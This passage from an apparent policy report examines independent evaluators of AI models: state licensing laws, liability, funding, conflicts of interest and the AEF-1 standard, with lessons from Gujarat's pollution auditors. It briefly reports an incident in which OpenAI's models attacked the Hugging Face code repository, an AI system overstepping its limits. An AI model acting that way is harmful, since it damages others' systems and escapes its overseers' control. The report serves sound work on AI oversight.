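Connecticut will run a pilot from October 2027 to March 2031. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), the Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five IVOs. Each applicant lists the harms it will assess and proposes its own definition of acceptable risk, with measurable targets. A developer that joins can offer its verification as evidence when a private party sues over injury or property damage, if the harm is within the scope the state approved. The developer cannot use the verification against the state's own enforcement, and it loses the benefit if it acted recklessly or misled the IVO.

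In a statement published by Fathom, the law professor Gillian Hadfield praised the approach as one where government sets the safety outcomes and licensed experts verify them. In Connecticut, though, the IVO proposes the acceptable level of risk and the state approves or rejects the application. Skill at measuring how often an AI model causes harm doesn't qualify anyone to decide how much harm is acceptable. Kalkar and colleagues would leave the choice of risks to lawmakers and the criteria to separate standards bodies.

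From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers of the most heavily trained models to hire an outside auditor every year if the developer's annual revenue is above $500 million. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of these models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The audit report must describe its method, list the people involved and carry the lead auditor's signature. The developer chooses the auditor, and Kalkar and colleagues found no provision in the law for an authority to approve auditors beforehand.

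An Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has followed the Act's rules, which include publishing a safety framework and complying with it. An auditor could therefore find full compliance without running the model. Under the proposed federal FRONTIER Act, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, an auditor would check whether a developer follows its own framework, while a licensed IVO would assess whether the framework, if followed, adequately reduces catastrophic risk. A compliance auditor has the skills for the first job, but the second is harder and calls for people who understand how a model could cause a catastrophe. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, the IVO rules would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee.

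| Measure | Who approves the evaluator | Who must use one |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Government Operations Agency | Nobody |
| California AB 1405 | The same agency registers auditors from 2029 | Nobody, but auditors must register |
| Connecticut pilot | Department of Consumer Protection | Nobody |
| Illinois SB 315 | No authority named | Large developers, every year from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Department of Commerce, for IVOs | Large developers for audits, very large ones also for IVO assessments |

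The European Union's code of practice sets conditions for the evaluation itself. The International Network notes that an appendix to the code requires reproducibility, internal validity (the test is sound in itself) and external validity (its results carry over to real conditions). Regulators can apply these requirements to finished work without first deciding who may do it, but they need their own competent staff to judge whether an evaluation meets them.

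Anthropic circulated a different proposal in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that evaluators would not need a licence. Kalkar and colleagues add that the government could act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk" from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control of a model. The harm would have to be on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic replied that a passage overriding some state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite the passage. This does not answer the objection that an unqualified evaluator could make the finding the government needs before it can act.

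### The dispute over licences

Supporters of licensing argue that buyers cannot tell good evaluators from bad ones. Brown told Fathom that accreditation is the first thing he would build, because clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". A large company that wants an evaluation calls one of a few well-known evaluators. A licence would at least guarantee a minimum of skill and care.

One objection is that evaluation methods are too immature for anyone to set that minimum. Brown himself says there is no firm standard for sufficient testing. If a regulator approved today's methods, evaluators might keep using them after better ones appeared, because switching could put their licence at risk.

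The laws and bills reduce this danger by leaving much of the method open. In California, applicants propose their own methods, and the agency must review its criteria regularly. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a bill in Ohio would let the state revoke a licence when an evaluator's methods become obsolete. But two licensed evaluators may then use different methods and produce results that cannot be compared. A licence of this kind can show that an organisation has qualified staff and keeps proper records, but not that its tests measure what it claims.

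Licensing could also protect established firms. Applications, security checks and insurance cost a small organisation proportionately more than a large one. In California, the groups that advise on the criteria must include engineers from competing AI companies, so companies that IVOs will assess help shape the criteria for choosing IVOs. AB 1405 excuses licensed accountants from some of its reporting and independence rules if they meet certain conditions, presumably because the state's accountancy board already supervises them, but that supervision doesn't ensure that they can elicit a model's abilities.

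Yet an unlicensed market also favours established firms, as Brown's description shows. A cheap licence could help a capable but unknown newcomer, while an expensive one would keep it out. Kalkar and colleagues propose lighter paperwork for small organisations and grants for new ones.

Licensing evaluators makes most sense for work that a regulator can check, such as running an agreed set of hacking exercises and counting the successes correctly. It makes much less sense for judging whether a model's overall risk is low, because there is no agreed method for doing so and a regulator would have little to examine beyond the evaluator's reputation.

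### When an evaluator is wrong

A competent evaluator will sometimes be wrong. If 100 evaluators each correctly calculate a 95 per cent confidence interval, about five of the intervals will miss the true value. A regulator who punished every error would punish some evaluators for bad luck.

Connecticut law lets the commissioner remove an IVO if a model it verified causes the kind of harm the IVO's programme was meant to prevent, but only if the harm reflects a material deficiency in the programme's methods, standards or processes. The commissioner therefore has to examine the IVO's work as well as the harm.

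Removing an IVO may protect future customers, but it does not compensate anyone already hurt. If a hospital buys a system because of a favourable report and the system injures a patient, the patient might blame the hospital, the developer or the evaluator. Fathom describes the question of who is liable as almost entirely unresolved.

Kalkar and colleagues report that a federal discussion draft from June 2026 would have given licensed IVOs immunity from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, so an IVO would not have been liable for mere carelessness. Immunity would encourage more organisations to do the work, but it would also remove one of the main reasons to do it well. Under unlimited liability, evaluators might refuse work, like the credit rating agencies that withheld their consent after 2010, or they might qualify their conclusions so heavily that they became useless.

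Insurance is a possible compromise, because an insurer can cover honest mistakes and charge careless firms more. But insurers set prices from past claims, and there are few for AI evaluation. Brown wants cover designed for the profession instead of general liability policies.

Financial auditors have most of what AI evaluators lack, including licences, published standards, inspections and the threat of lawsuits. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress barred them from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. They check a fixed set of accounts against written rules, so a court can compare what an auditor did with what the rules required. Chowdhury, by contrast, told Fathom that she works out with the client what counts as good performance "a hundred percent of the time." Someone who sued an AI evaluator for carelessness would first have to establish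 what a careful evaluator would have done.

### Where the capacity is

Competence also depends on equipment and money. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR used about $400,000 of computing credits to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's models attacked the code repository Hugging Face. OpenAI supplied the credits free, and few evaluators could have paid for them themselves. For the investigation, METR used a model from the same family as those involved in the attack.

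*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines how unevenly the capacity for independent evaluation is spread. Its framework separates authority over a test's design from control of the computers, models and funding needed to run it. The paper applies this framework to 12 African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by the international network of government institutes.

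Only two of the African projects reached a high level of independence, and in both, African researchers controlled the design and the resources. Where they controlled the design but not the resources, their independence was at most partial. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that some of this link follows from their definitions, which count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Lack of equipment was not always the obstacle. In one study of fetal ultrasound, hospitals in five African countries supplied scans, while researchers elsewhere designed the study and analysed the scans on a single consumer-grade graphics processor.

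In the joint exercises, the institutes that led the work also ran the models. Of the ten members, only Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs, so national wealth does not fully explain who runs the models. Kenya's staff first annotated answers in Kiswahili. In a later exercise they wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, which the lead institute ran and scored with its own tools. The records do not show whether Kenya chose this role.

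In that exercise, the automatic scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institute belongs to the network, and the Kenyan staff who could best spot errors in Kiswahili did not control the scoring tools. A licensing scheme that required every evaluator to have its own computing resources would exclude groups like theirs. If the scheme approved consortia instead, it could require a consortium to include people with their knowledge of Kiswahili before testing a model in that language.

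## Independence and who pays

An evaluator can have all the skill and equipment it needs and still depend on the company whose system it tests. NPR reported that executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a document in September 2026 pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". An evaluator is independent if nobody can control its findings or make one finding more rewarding for it than another. A developer can gain such influence by choosing the evaluator, paying it, owning part of it, setting its question, or deciding whether to invite it back. Many evaluators are independent in only some of these respects.

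### Where independence can fail

A developer that chooses its evaluator can affect the result without influencing the evaluator. Suppose several evaluators are all honest and charge the same fixed fee, but some have stricter standards than others. A developer that knows their reputations can hire a lenient one, which will report exactly what it believes. Kalkar and colleagues recount that before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that failed to get an AAA rating for its securities from one agency could take them to a more lenient one.

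The fee for an evaluation may be only a small part of the money at stake. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning millions of dollars from it as a consultant. According to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it did not want to upset a valuable client. Checking only whether the audit fee was reasonable would not have revealed the problem. Accenture has a similar potential conflict, because it evaluates Anthropic from inside and also promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses. NPR found that the two companies' press releases did not mention this. Accenture's evaluators won't necessarily be lenient, but a harsh report could make the tools harder to sell.

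Ownership can matter even when no customer has special influence. Gray Swan, a security company that tests models for the leading laboratories, raised $40 million from investors including Snowflake Ventures and Samsung Next, according to RegTech Analyst's *Gray Swan raises $40m to make AI deployment secure*. Both belong to companies that sell AI products. An investor with a small stake is unlikely to dictate a test score, but it may have views on which customers Gray Swan should seek. Evaluators can also own shares in the industry they measure. Epoch AI invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, and its page *Our funding* explains that any gains would give it more capacity in scenarios where its work matters most. This is a reasonable hedge, but it means Epoch profits slightly when investors are enthusiastic about AI.

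Somebody else may also limit what an evaluator examines, even if the evaluator is free to report whatever it finds. SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for testing the Astra model's knowledge of biology before release. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluation conditions, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. The deadline forced SecureBio to cut the scope of its work, without OpenAI having to tell it what to leave out. NPR reports that SecureBio ended up with four days. Illinois law will let developers influence what is examined more directly, because auditors will check whether a developer has followed a safety framework that the developer wrote.

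METR is the hardest case, because it charges developers nothing and uses its own method, but needs their permission to test unreleased models. If METR publishes a harsh report, the developer can accept the criticism politely and then not offer METR its next model. It can do this without making a threat, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the developer was punishing METR or was just busy with the release. METR acknowledged this pressure in one report, writing that its use of nonpublic models and free computing power "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". Barnes, who founded METR, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that it was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

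In November 2026 METR criticised Anthropic, which had invited it in and let its researchers study internal data for about 11 weeks and interview staff. METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration" in the company's AI development, the news site KSL reported. METR published this shortly before Anthropic's planned stock market listing, when criticism could have been expensive. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. The episode is good evidence that METR will publish unwelcome findings. It is weaker evidence about the pressure on evaluators to please the companies that give them access, which would show up in later invitations or in the wording of less critical reports.

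### What a favourable report is worth

A simple calculation gives a baseline for judging how much an evaluator's dependence can weaken its reports as evidence. Suppose a sound test passes 90 per cent of safe systems and 10 per cent of unsafe ones, and a reader initially thinks a system equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Out of 200 such systems, 100 are safe and 90 of those pass, along with 10 of the 100 unsafe ones. Ninety of the 100 favourable reports are therefore right, so a favourable report should raise the reader's confidence that the system is safe from 50 to 90 per cent.

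Now suppose that the evaluator turns half of its unfavourable results into favourable ones. Five of the 10 safe systems that failed now pass, and so do 45 of the 90 unsafe ones. The evaluator issues 150 favourable reports, 95 of them about safe systems, so a favourable report raises the reader's confidence that a system is safe to only about 63 per cent. Of the 50 remaining unfavourable reports, 45 are about unsafe systems, so an unfavourable report is still right 90 per cent of the time.

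If s is the share of unfavourable results that the evaluator changes, then

P(safe | favourable report) = (0.9 + 0.1s) / (1 + s)

| Unfavourable results changed | Confidence that a system is safe after a favourable report | Confidence that it is unsafe after an unfavourable report |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 83% | 90% |
| 1 in 4 | 74% | 90% |
| 1 in 2 | 63% | 90% |
| All | 50% | No such reports |

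The first few changes reduce the worth of a favourable report the most. Its worth falls even if the reader has no reason to suspect a particular evaluator. If one evaluator in five changes half its unfavourable results, the other four change none, and the reader cannot tell which is which, a favourable report is worth 83 per cent, as in the second row.

Choosing among evaluators has a similar effect even if none of them changes its findings. Suppose a developer can go to up to three honest evaluators in turn and publishes only the first pass. If the evaluators' errors are unrelated, 99.9 per cent of safe systems will get a pass, and so will 27.1 per cent of unsafe ones. A reader of the published report should then be about 79 per cent confident that the system is safe, rather than 90 per cent.

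On this model, METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report is fully credible, because an evaluator that wants to be invited back has no reason to invent a criticism. But the model includes only pressure that favours the developer. Donors who fear that AI will cause a catastrophe might welcome alarming findings, and an evaluator that yielded to them would make its unfavourable reports less credible, but not its favourable ones. METR has both kinds of incentive. That does not show that it acts on either, but a reader cannot discount only its favourable reports.

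The model also assumes that an evaluator changes results at random. In practice, a narrow failure is easier to turn into a pass than a clear one, and the best field evidence on dependent auditors shows that pattern.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The number of results a dependent evaluator changes is usually unknown, because nobody repeats the test. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which researchers, working with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, did repeat the tests.

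Since 1996, plants likely to cause heavy pollution had hired and paid private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent the regulator a report. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off those who filed inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, about $200 to $300. Doing the work properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

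The experiment covered 473 plants, about half of which moved to a new system. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat readings received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

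Late in the second year the colleges also checked plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. At those plants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance with the legal limit. For fine particles from boilers, auditors reported 7 per cent of plants over the limit, while the checks found 59 per cent. Auditors reported 73 per cent of these readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, while the checks found 19 per cent in that range. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report compliance falsely.

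Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year, and they reported more pollution when the plant was not paying them, so better auditors do not explain the change. Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, but the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. Most of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the heaviest penalties.

If all the auditors' errors favoured the plants, a rough estimate from the published figures is that 66 per cent of "compliant" readings were true under the old system and 92 per cent under the new one. These are close to the 63 and 90 per cent in the invented example, though partly by luck.

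Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms as a package, so they cannot say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but that comparison was not randomised. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Without repeat checks, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. Without random assignment, auditors could still win business by being known as lenient. A fixed fee below the cost of sampling would tempt auditors to skip it. The researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves, so the experiment did not test whether the plants would have paid into it.

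3ie (2019), a research funder that supported the study, reports that the regulator approved the study's main ideas (random assignment, a predetermined fee and repeat checks) in 2012 and put them into practice in January 2015.

Much of this could work for AI. A second team could rerun a fifth of an evaluator's tasks with the same harness and model version, then compare the results. But an AI evaluator with excellent incentives may still choose a poor harness. Gujarat's auditors needed only a reason to take water samples, because they already knew how.

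### How AI evaluators are funded

Donations pay for most of METR's work. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced that it would receive about $17 million through a funding initiative housed at TED, the conference organisation. Its other supporters include foundations, wealthy individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute, and it earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. METR accepts no money from AI companies, but it uses a significant amount of free computing from them. It also refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies, though Barnes had earlier written that METR was open to such gifts if they made up less than half its funding and did not come from senior decision-makers.

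Unlike METR, Apollo Research asks the organisations that commission its work to pay a fair market price, as clients do in established industries (*Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*, 2025). It refuses payment that depends on the result, as well as grants and investments from organisations it evaluates. It also keeps anyone with a financial interest in such an organisation off that evaluation. These rules deal with the price of one evaluation, but neither they nor METR's practice of working for free removes the hope of another contract.

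Epoch AI is funded by both grants and work for AI companies. Since June 2022 it has received about $48 million from one grant-maker, Coefficient Giving, nearly half of it in October 2026. It has also worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, for example by developing the FrontierMath benchmark for OpenAI. Epoch says it seeks full editorial independence over anything it publishes from such work, and charges at least what industry consultants would. A funder that provides so much of an organisation's income could influence it as much as any client could, although a grant-maker has no AI model of its own in the rankings.

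Vals AI, which tests models on legal, financial and other professional work, relies on venture capital and sales. In *Series A*, Krishnan (2026), who runs the company, announced that it had raised $40 million at a valuation of $400 million, and that its revenue had grown eightfold compared with the whole of 2025. Five leading developers have cited its results in their model cards. According to Sacra's *Vals AI*, the company sells both to businesses that use AI and to the laboratories that build it. Because a laboratory would like a high score while a bank choosing a model wants an accurate one, the split of revenue between the two kinds of customer matters more than the total, but Krishnan does not give it.

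The venture capital firm a16z, the lead investor in Vals, sees an opening for an independent scorekeeper. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Investing in Vals*, compare the role to that of Moody's and S&P in credit markets. That precedent is less reassuring than they seem to intend. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of one rating agency, where the team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them. The gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades.

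| Evaluator | Main source of money | Pressure that remains |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations | Needs access and free computing from developers |
| Apollo Research | Fees from the organisations it works for | Hopes for further contracts |
| Epoch AI | Grants, with some paid work | Relies on one large donor, and has developers as clients |
| Vals AI | Investors and customers | Must grow, and sells to laboratories |
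| CAISI | Government | Politicians take an interest in its findings |

### Taking the choice away from developers

Several proposals would have developers pay for evaluations without choosing who carries them out. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each leading company pay 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. For spending of $19 billion to $100 billion, that comes to roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, in the same range as the audit fees of large American companies. A nonprofit would run the fund, and would select and pay the evaluators. They propose that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, start the fund. That would be quick, but a company could presumably leave if it disliked the results.

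Kalkar and colleagues want a law requiring companies to pay in advance, on a sliding scale, to an administrator that neither the companies nor the evaluators help govern. Parts of this plan have precedents. American public companies must pay fees that support the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, and drug companies pay fees toward the Food and Drug Administration's review of their products. But the Board supervises auditors, and each public company still hires and pays its own auditor. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can appoint an outside expert to review a firm at the firm's expense, which is closer to the proposal.

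Meta voluntarily funds, at arm's length, the Oversight Board that reviews its decisions about online content. It put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take the money back, and neither Meta nor anyone else can end a Board member's contract without the trustees' consent. The trust will run out unless Meta adds to it, so the Board's future still depends on Meta.

A levy alone would let developers choose a lenient evaluator at the fund's expense, so someone else must also assign the evaluators. Under Kalkar and colleagues' scheme, evaluators would submit plans for each job. A committee with fixed terms and conflict-of-interest rules would reject evaluators that lacked the skills or security, then compare the prices of the rest. If several qualified, rotation or competition would decide. A developer could object by documenting a conflict of interest or a gap in an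 evaluator's qualifications, but could not name a replacement. The fund would pay evaluators as they completed agreed stages. It would pay no bonus for a favourable result, and none for finding more failures, because that would bias evaluators towards finding them. The fund would also reserve money for repeating tests, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto its use.

This scheme's main weakness is the small number of evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms for one class of plant in two regions. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told NPR that the AI field has a few dozen such organisations worldwide, and far fewer can test what a model knows about dangerous pathogens. If only three could do a job, each would expect to evaluate the same developer again soon, whoever made the assignments. The committee would also have to draw on this small pool for members who understood the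 work.

Compulsory rotation would make evaluators change clients after a set period. Koivula and Tlaie recommend it, and point to similar obligations for listed companies in Britain. Rotation ends long relationships but does not change how the next evaluator is chosen, and an evaluator that must soon find a new client has a strong incentive to keep a reputation for being easy to work with. In Gujarat, auditors misreported 29 per cent of readings even though the state already limited an audit firm to three years at one plant. In the United States, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission argued for rotation after Enron, but Congress left it out of the 2002 reforms. A three-year limit would be loose for AI evaluators, because at the current pace of releases an evaluator could test about 18 of a laboratory's models before leaving. It would also add work, because each new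 evaluator would have to learn the laboratory's systems from the beginning.

Public institutes don't take the developer's money. CAISI could test DeepSeek's models without an invitation because anyone can download them. An institute with no legal power to demand access would need the company's consent to test an unreleased American model, much as METR does. Public institutes also answer to politicians. The Commerce Secretary's statement about CAISI's DeepSeek findings showed which results his department found useful. Kalkar and colleagues suggest it may be wise to shield the body that approves evaluators from political shifts and government salary caps, and the same reasoning applies to an institute that runs the tests.

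Air pollution research offers one way to balance the two influences. The Health Effects Institute is funded jointly by the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry, and one committee oversees its research while another reviews the results. The regulator and the industry may prefer different answers, but neither can get its preferred one by threatening to withdraw all the money. An AI equivalent would need a government willing to pay half, which is a demanding requirement.

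### What distance costs

Developers can reply that stricter independence would make evaluations less accurate, because an evaluator with no ties to them may have less access and a worse harness. McCandlish made a similar point when he wrote that most research happens inside the leading laboratories, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how fast AI is progressing. Personal ties are also hard to avoid in such a small field. NPR reported that METR had disclosed that some people on one evaluation had close relationships with AI company staff.

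An evaluator's independence may not make up for a poorer test. Suppose that a distant evaluator never changes a result, but its test passes 70 per cent of safe systems and 30 per cent of unsafe ones. At even prior odds, its favourable report raises confidence in safety to 70 per cent. If a close evaluator's test passes 90 per cent of safe systems and 10 per cent of unsafe ones, its favourable reports are at least as strong as evidence until it changes more than a third of its unfavourable results to favourable ones. Its unfavourable reports are always stronger, raising confidence that a system is unsafe to 90 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for the distant evaluator. A reader who was sure that the close evaluator changed only one unfavourable result in ten should therefore prefer it. However, while readers can often find out something about the quality of a test from its tasks and harness,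 they almost never learn how many results an evaluator changed.

METR's work at Anthropic supports the developers' argument up to a point. An evaluator that did not work with Anthropic could have read only the public risk report, not the internal data that led METR to call the report an understatement. But METR needed Anthropic's data for this, not its money. The experts who know a model best can also help with a test without deciding its result. CAISI used Z.ai's prompt in its mathematics tests of GLM-5.2, but chose the benchmarks and reported the scores itself.

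How far an evaluator should trust a developer's help depends on the score the developer wants. Z.ai wanted a high score in mathematics, so it had good reason to supply its best prompt. On a test of whether a model can help build a weapon, a high score could delay a release, so the same company's engineers would have a reason not to try as hard. An evaluator could take a developer's advice fairly freely on the first kind of test, but on the second it would have to find out for itself what the model can do and compare its results with the developer's.

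## Disclosure of funding and conflicts of interest

Few evaluators can be fully independent of the companies whose models they test, so most disclose their remaining ties and leave readers to take them into account. How much this helps depends on which ties evaluators have to declare and what readers can do with the information.

### What counts as a conflict

A conflict of interest is a financial, professional or personal tie that could influence an evaluator's judgement. The US Institute of Medicine's *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice* (2009) defines it as a set of circumstances that creates a risk of undue influence. On this definition, a conflict arises from someone's position, whether or not it affects their conduct. A judge who owns shares in a company has a conflict in that company's lawsuit even if she rules fairly. Pointing out an evaluator's conflict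 is therefore not an accusation of bias, and evaluators cannot rebut it by saying they were honest.

The definition suits outsiders, who can often discover a tie but almost never see its influence. METR's conflict policy rests on the same idea. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes the test METR gives its staff, who write down the full details of a potential conflict and then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

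Suppose that a tester who owns Google shares is due to evaluate a Google model. She can declare the shares in the report (disclosure) or hand the work to a colleague (recusal), or her employer can forbid testers to own such shares (prohibition). Disclosure is easiest for the evaluator, because it leaves the reader to work out how much the shares matter. Recusal requires a colleague with the same skills, and a small organisation may not have one. Prohibition can lose an organisation money or staff. METR gave up a source of income when it refused donations from employees of the leading AI companies.

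### What AEF-1 requires

The main standard for AI evaluators, AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), relies mostly on disclosure. It dates from 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators that Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, founded and chairs. The members wrote the rules they follow. SecureBio, for example, helped develop the standard and adopted it.

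AEF-1 covers an evaluator's access, its conflicts of interest, its freedom to analyse the evidence, its account of its methods, and its handling of sensitive information. An evaluator can fill in the standard's checklist and publish it with the report. The part on conflicts includes these requirements:

- Under 2.2, the "system provider", the company whose model is under test, must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
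- Under 2.3, the evaluator must publish a conflict-of-interest policy and put it into practice.
- Under 2.4, the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. The evaluator has to disclose equity stakes held by the system provider's competitors, for example, and answer whether any staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors".

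Requirement 2.2 is a prohibition, and 2.4 requires disclosure. In explaining how it meets this part of the standard, SecureBio says it never accepts funding that depends on its results. It asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and takes no money from others, and it states in each public report which arrangement applied.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets stricter terms for evaluators who work inside a company. The open letter, which more than 100 people had signed when it appeared in September, would rule out any evaluator that a leading AI company owns or governs, or that has "other significant commercial business" with such companies. Accenture would have trouble meeting that condition, because it promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses while evaluating Anthropic from inside. But no company has to follow the letter.

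### Bak-Coleman's objections

Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who studies collective behaviour, published his first criticism of the forum on 28 November 2026. He argued that its twelve member organisations belong to the same network as the companies they assess. Billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, which fund evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. Much of the money comes from donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI. Bak-Coleman asked readers to imagine the same arrangement with BP and Shell as the companies and "Carboniferous Giving" as the charity.

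People involved in the forum replied by pointing him to AEF-1. He answered on 3 December with *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, which looks for conflicts of interest that AEF-1 would miss. He complains that the standard runs to about 19 pages without engaging with the large literature on conflicts of interest, and that about a third of its 39 references are self-citations.

Bak-Coleman's strongest objection is to the word "simultaneously". An evaluator who left the company last month, just finished a consulting contract there, or is considering a job offer from it can truthfully answer "No". He gives two examples. One researcher consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion, is listed as a contributor to its GPT-4o system card, and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. Another left OpenAI for METR and worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI,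 and the report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention the earlier job.

The last case is METR's assessment of Anthropic before the company's stock market listing. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR answered "No" to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment. The answer was accurate, and METR went beyond the checklist by disclosing the talks in its own report, which is Bak-Coleman's source for them. It is harder to see why the evaluator stayed on the project. Under American law, a federal official who is negotiating for a job with a company commits a crime by taking part, without a waiver, in a matter that affects the company's finances, even if the official discloses the talks. METR did criticise Anthropic's risk report, so the talks evidently did not produce a flattering assessment, but outsiders cannot tell whether they softened any of it.

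Scientific journals have long dealt with recent jobs by setting a period for disclosure. As Bak-Coleman notes, PNAS, a leading American science journal, treats competing interests as relevant if they arose within 48 months before submission. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose disclosure form many medical journals use, asks for most financial relationships from the past 36 months, and for support of the work itself since its initial planning. AEF-1 could easily adopt either period. Unlike a ban on past ties, a disclosure rule excludes nobody.

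Bak-Coleman's second objection concerns competitors. Requirement 2.2 bars control by the company under test but not by its rivals, so OpenAI could control an evaluator of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic an evaluator of OpenAI's. His example is Goodfire, which OpenAI announced as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds its stake, Goodfire would have to declare it under AEF-1 but could then continue as an assessor. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If the stake had an effect, it would make Goodfire's findings about OpenAI harsher, so it would be a reason to doubt only the unfavourable reports. The forum's own letter is stricter, because its ban on ownership applies to all the leading AI companies.

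The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology restrict voting on the panels that write their treatment guidelines. A panellist with ties to a company whose product competes with one under discussion may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations. An evaluation team could similarly let a conflicted expert help design the tasks but exclude that person from the final judgement.

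The remaining objections concern evaluators' relatives and donors. AEF-1 covers shares held directly by a spouse, partner or dependant. Bak-Coleman imagines a founder of an AI company who gives his shares to his sister, leaves to start an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity, and assesses his old company while his sister offers him a job there. No specific question on the checklist would cover any of this. The father has also invested in the company, and Bak-Coleman objects that evaluators need not disclose their donors' stakes.

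| Tie | Under AEF-1 | A stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| A tester left the company last year | No specific question | Declare it (PNAS, medical journals) |
| A tester is discussing a job there | No specific question | Stand aside (US federal officials) |
| A rival owns part of the evaluator | Declare it | Discuss but do not vote (heart guidelines) |
| A tester's sister owns shares | No specific question | Declare it if a reasonable outsider would trust the report less (METR) |
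| A donor owns shares | No specific question | Refuse gifts from company employees (METR) |

Requirement 2.4 is general enough that a conscientious evaluator could read it as covering every row of the table. In practice, people answer only the questions on the form, and a "No" beside a question about employment looks reassuring.

Bak-Coleman goes further and calls the evaluations themselves captured, meaning that they serve the industry they are supposed to check. But his evidence shows only ties, which are compatible with honest work, and METR's criticism of Anthropic fits poorly with so strong a word. He also treats the network's money as if it all biased evaluators in the same direction, although a donor who grew rich from AI shares may also fear AI and welcome alarming findings. He is still right that independence has to be visible to people who do not know the evaluators personally.

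### A policy with numbers in it

Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* shows how informative a good funding disclosure can be. It reports that 6 per cent of the organisation's 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32 per cent from those of Anthropic employees. All of this money was donated without conditions on its use, and none came from the companies themselves. When Transluce last updated the policy, on 3 November 2026, it had done no paid evaluations, though its rules allow them if both it and the developer disclose that the developer paid.

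The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up, names the panel's funders: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the report gives no amounts or conditions, and no declarations of the members' own interests. They do not regard these omissions as evidence that anyone has captured the panel. But a reader who knows only that Germany contributed cannot tell whether it paid for a minor expense or the whole secretariat.

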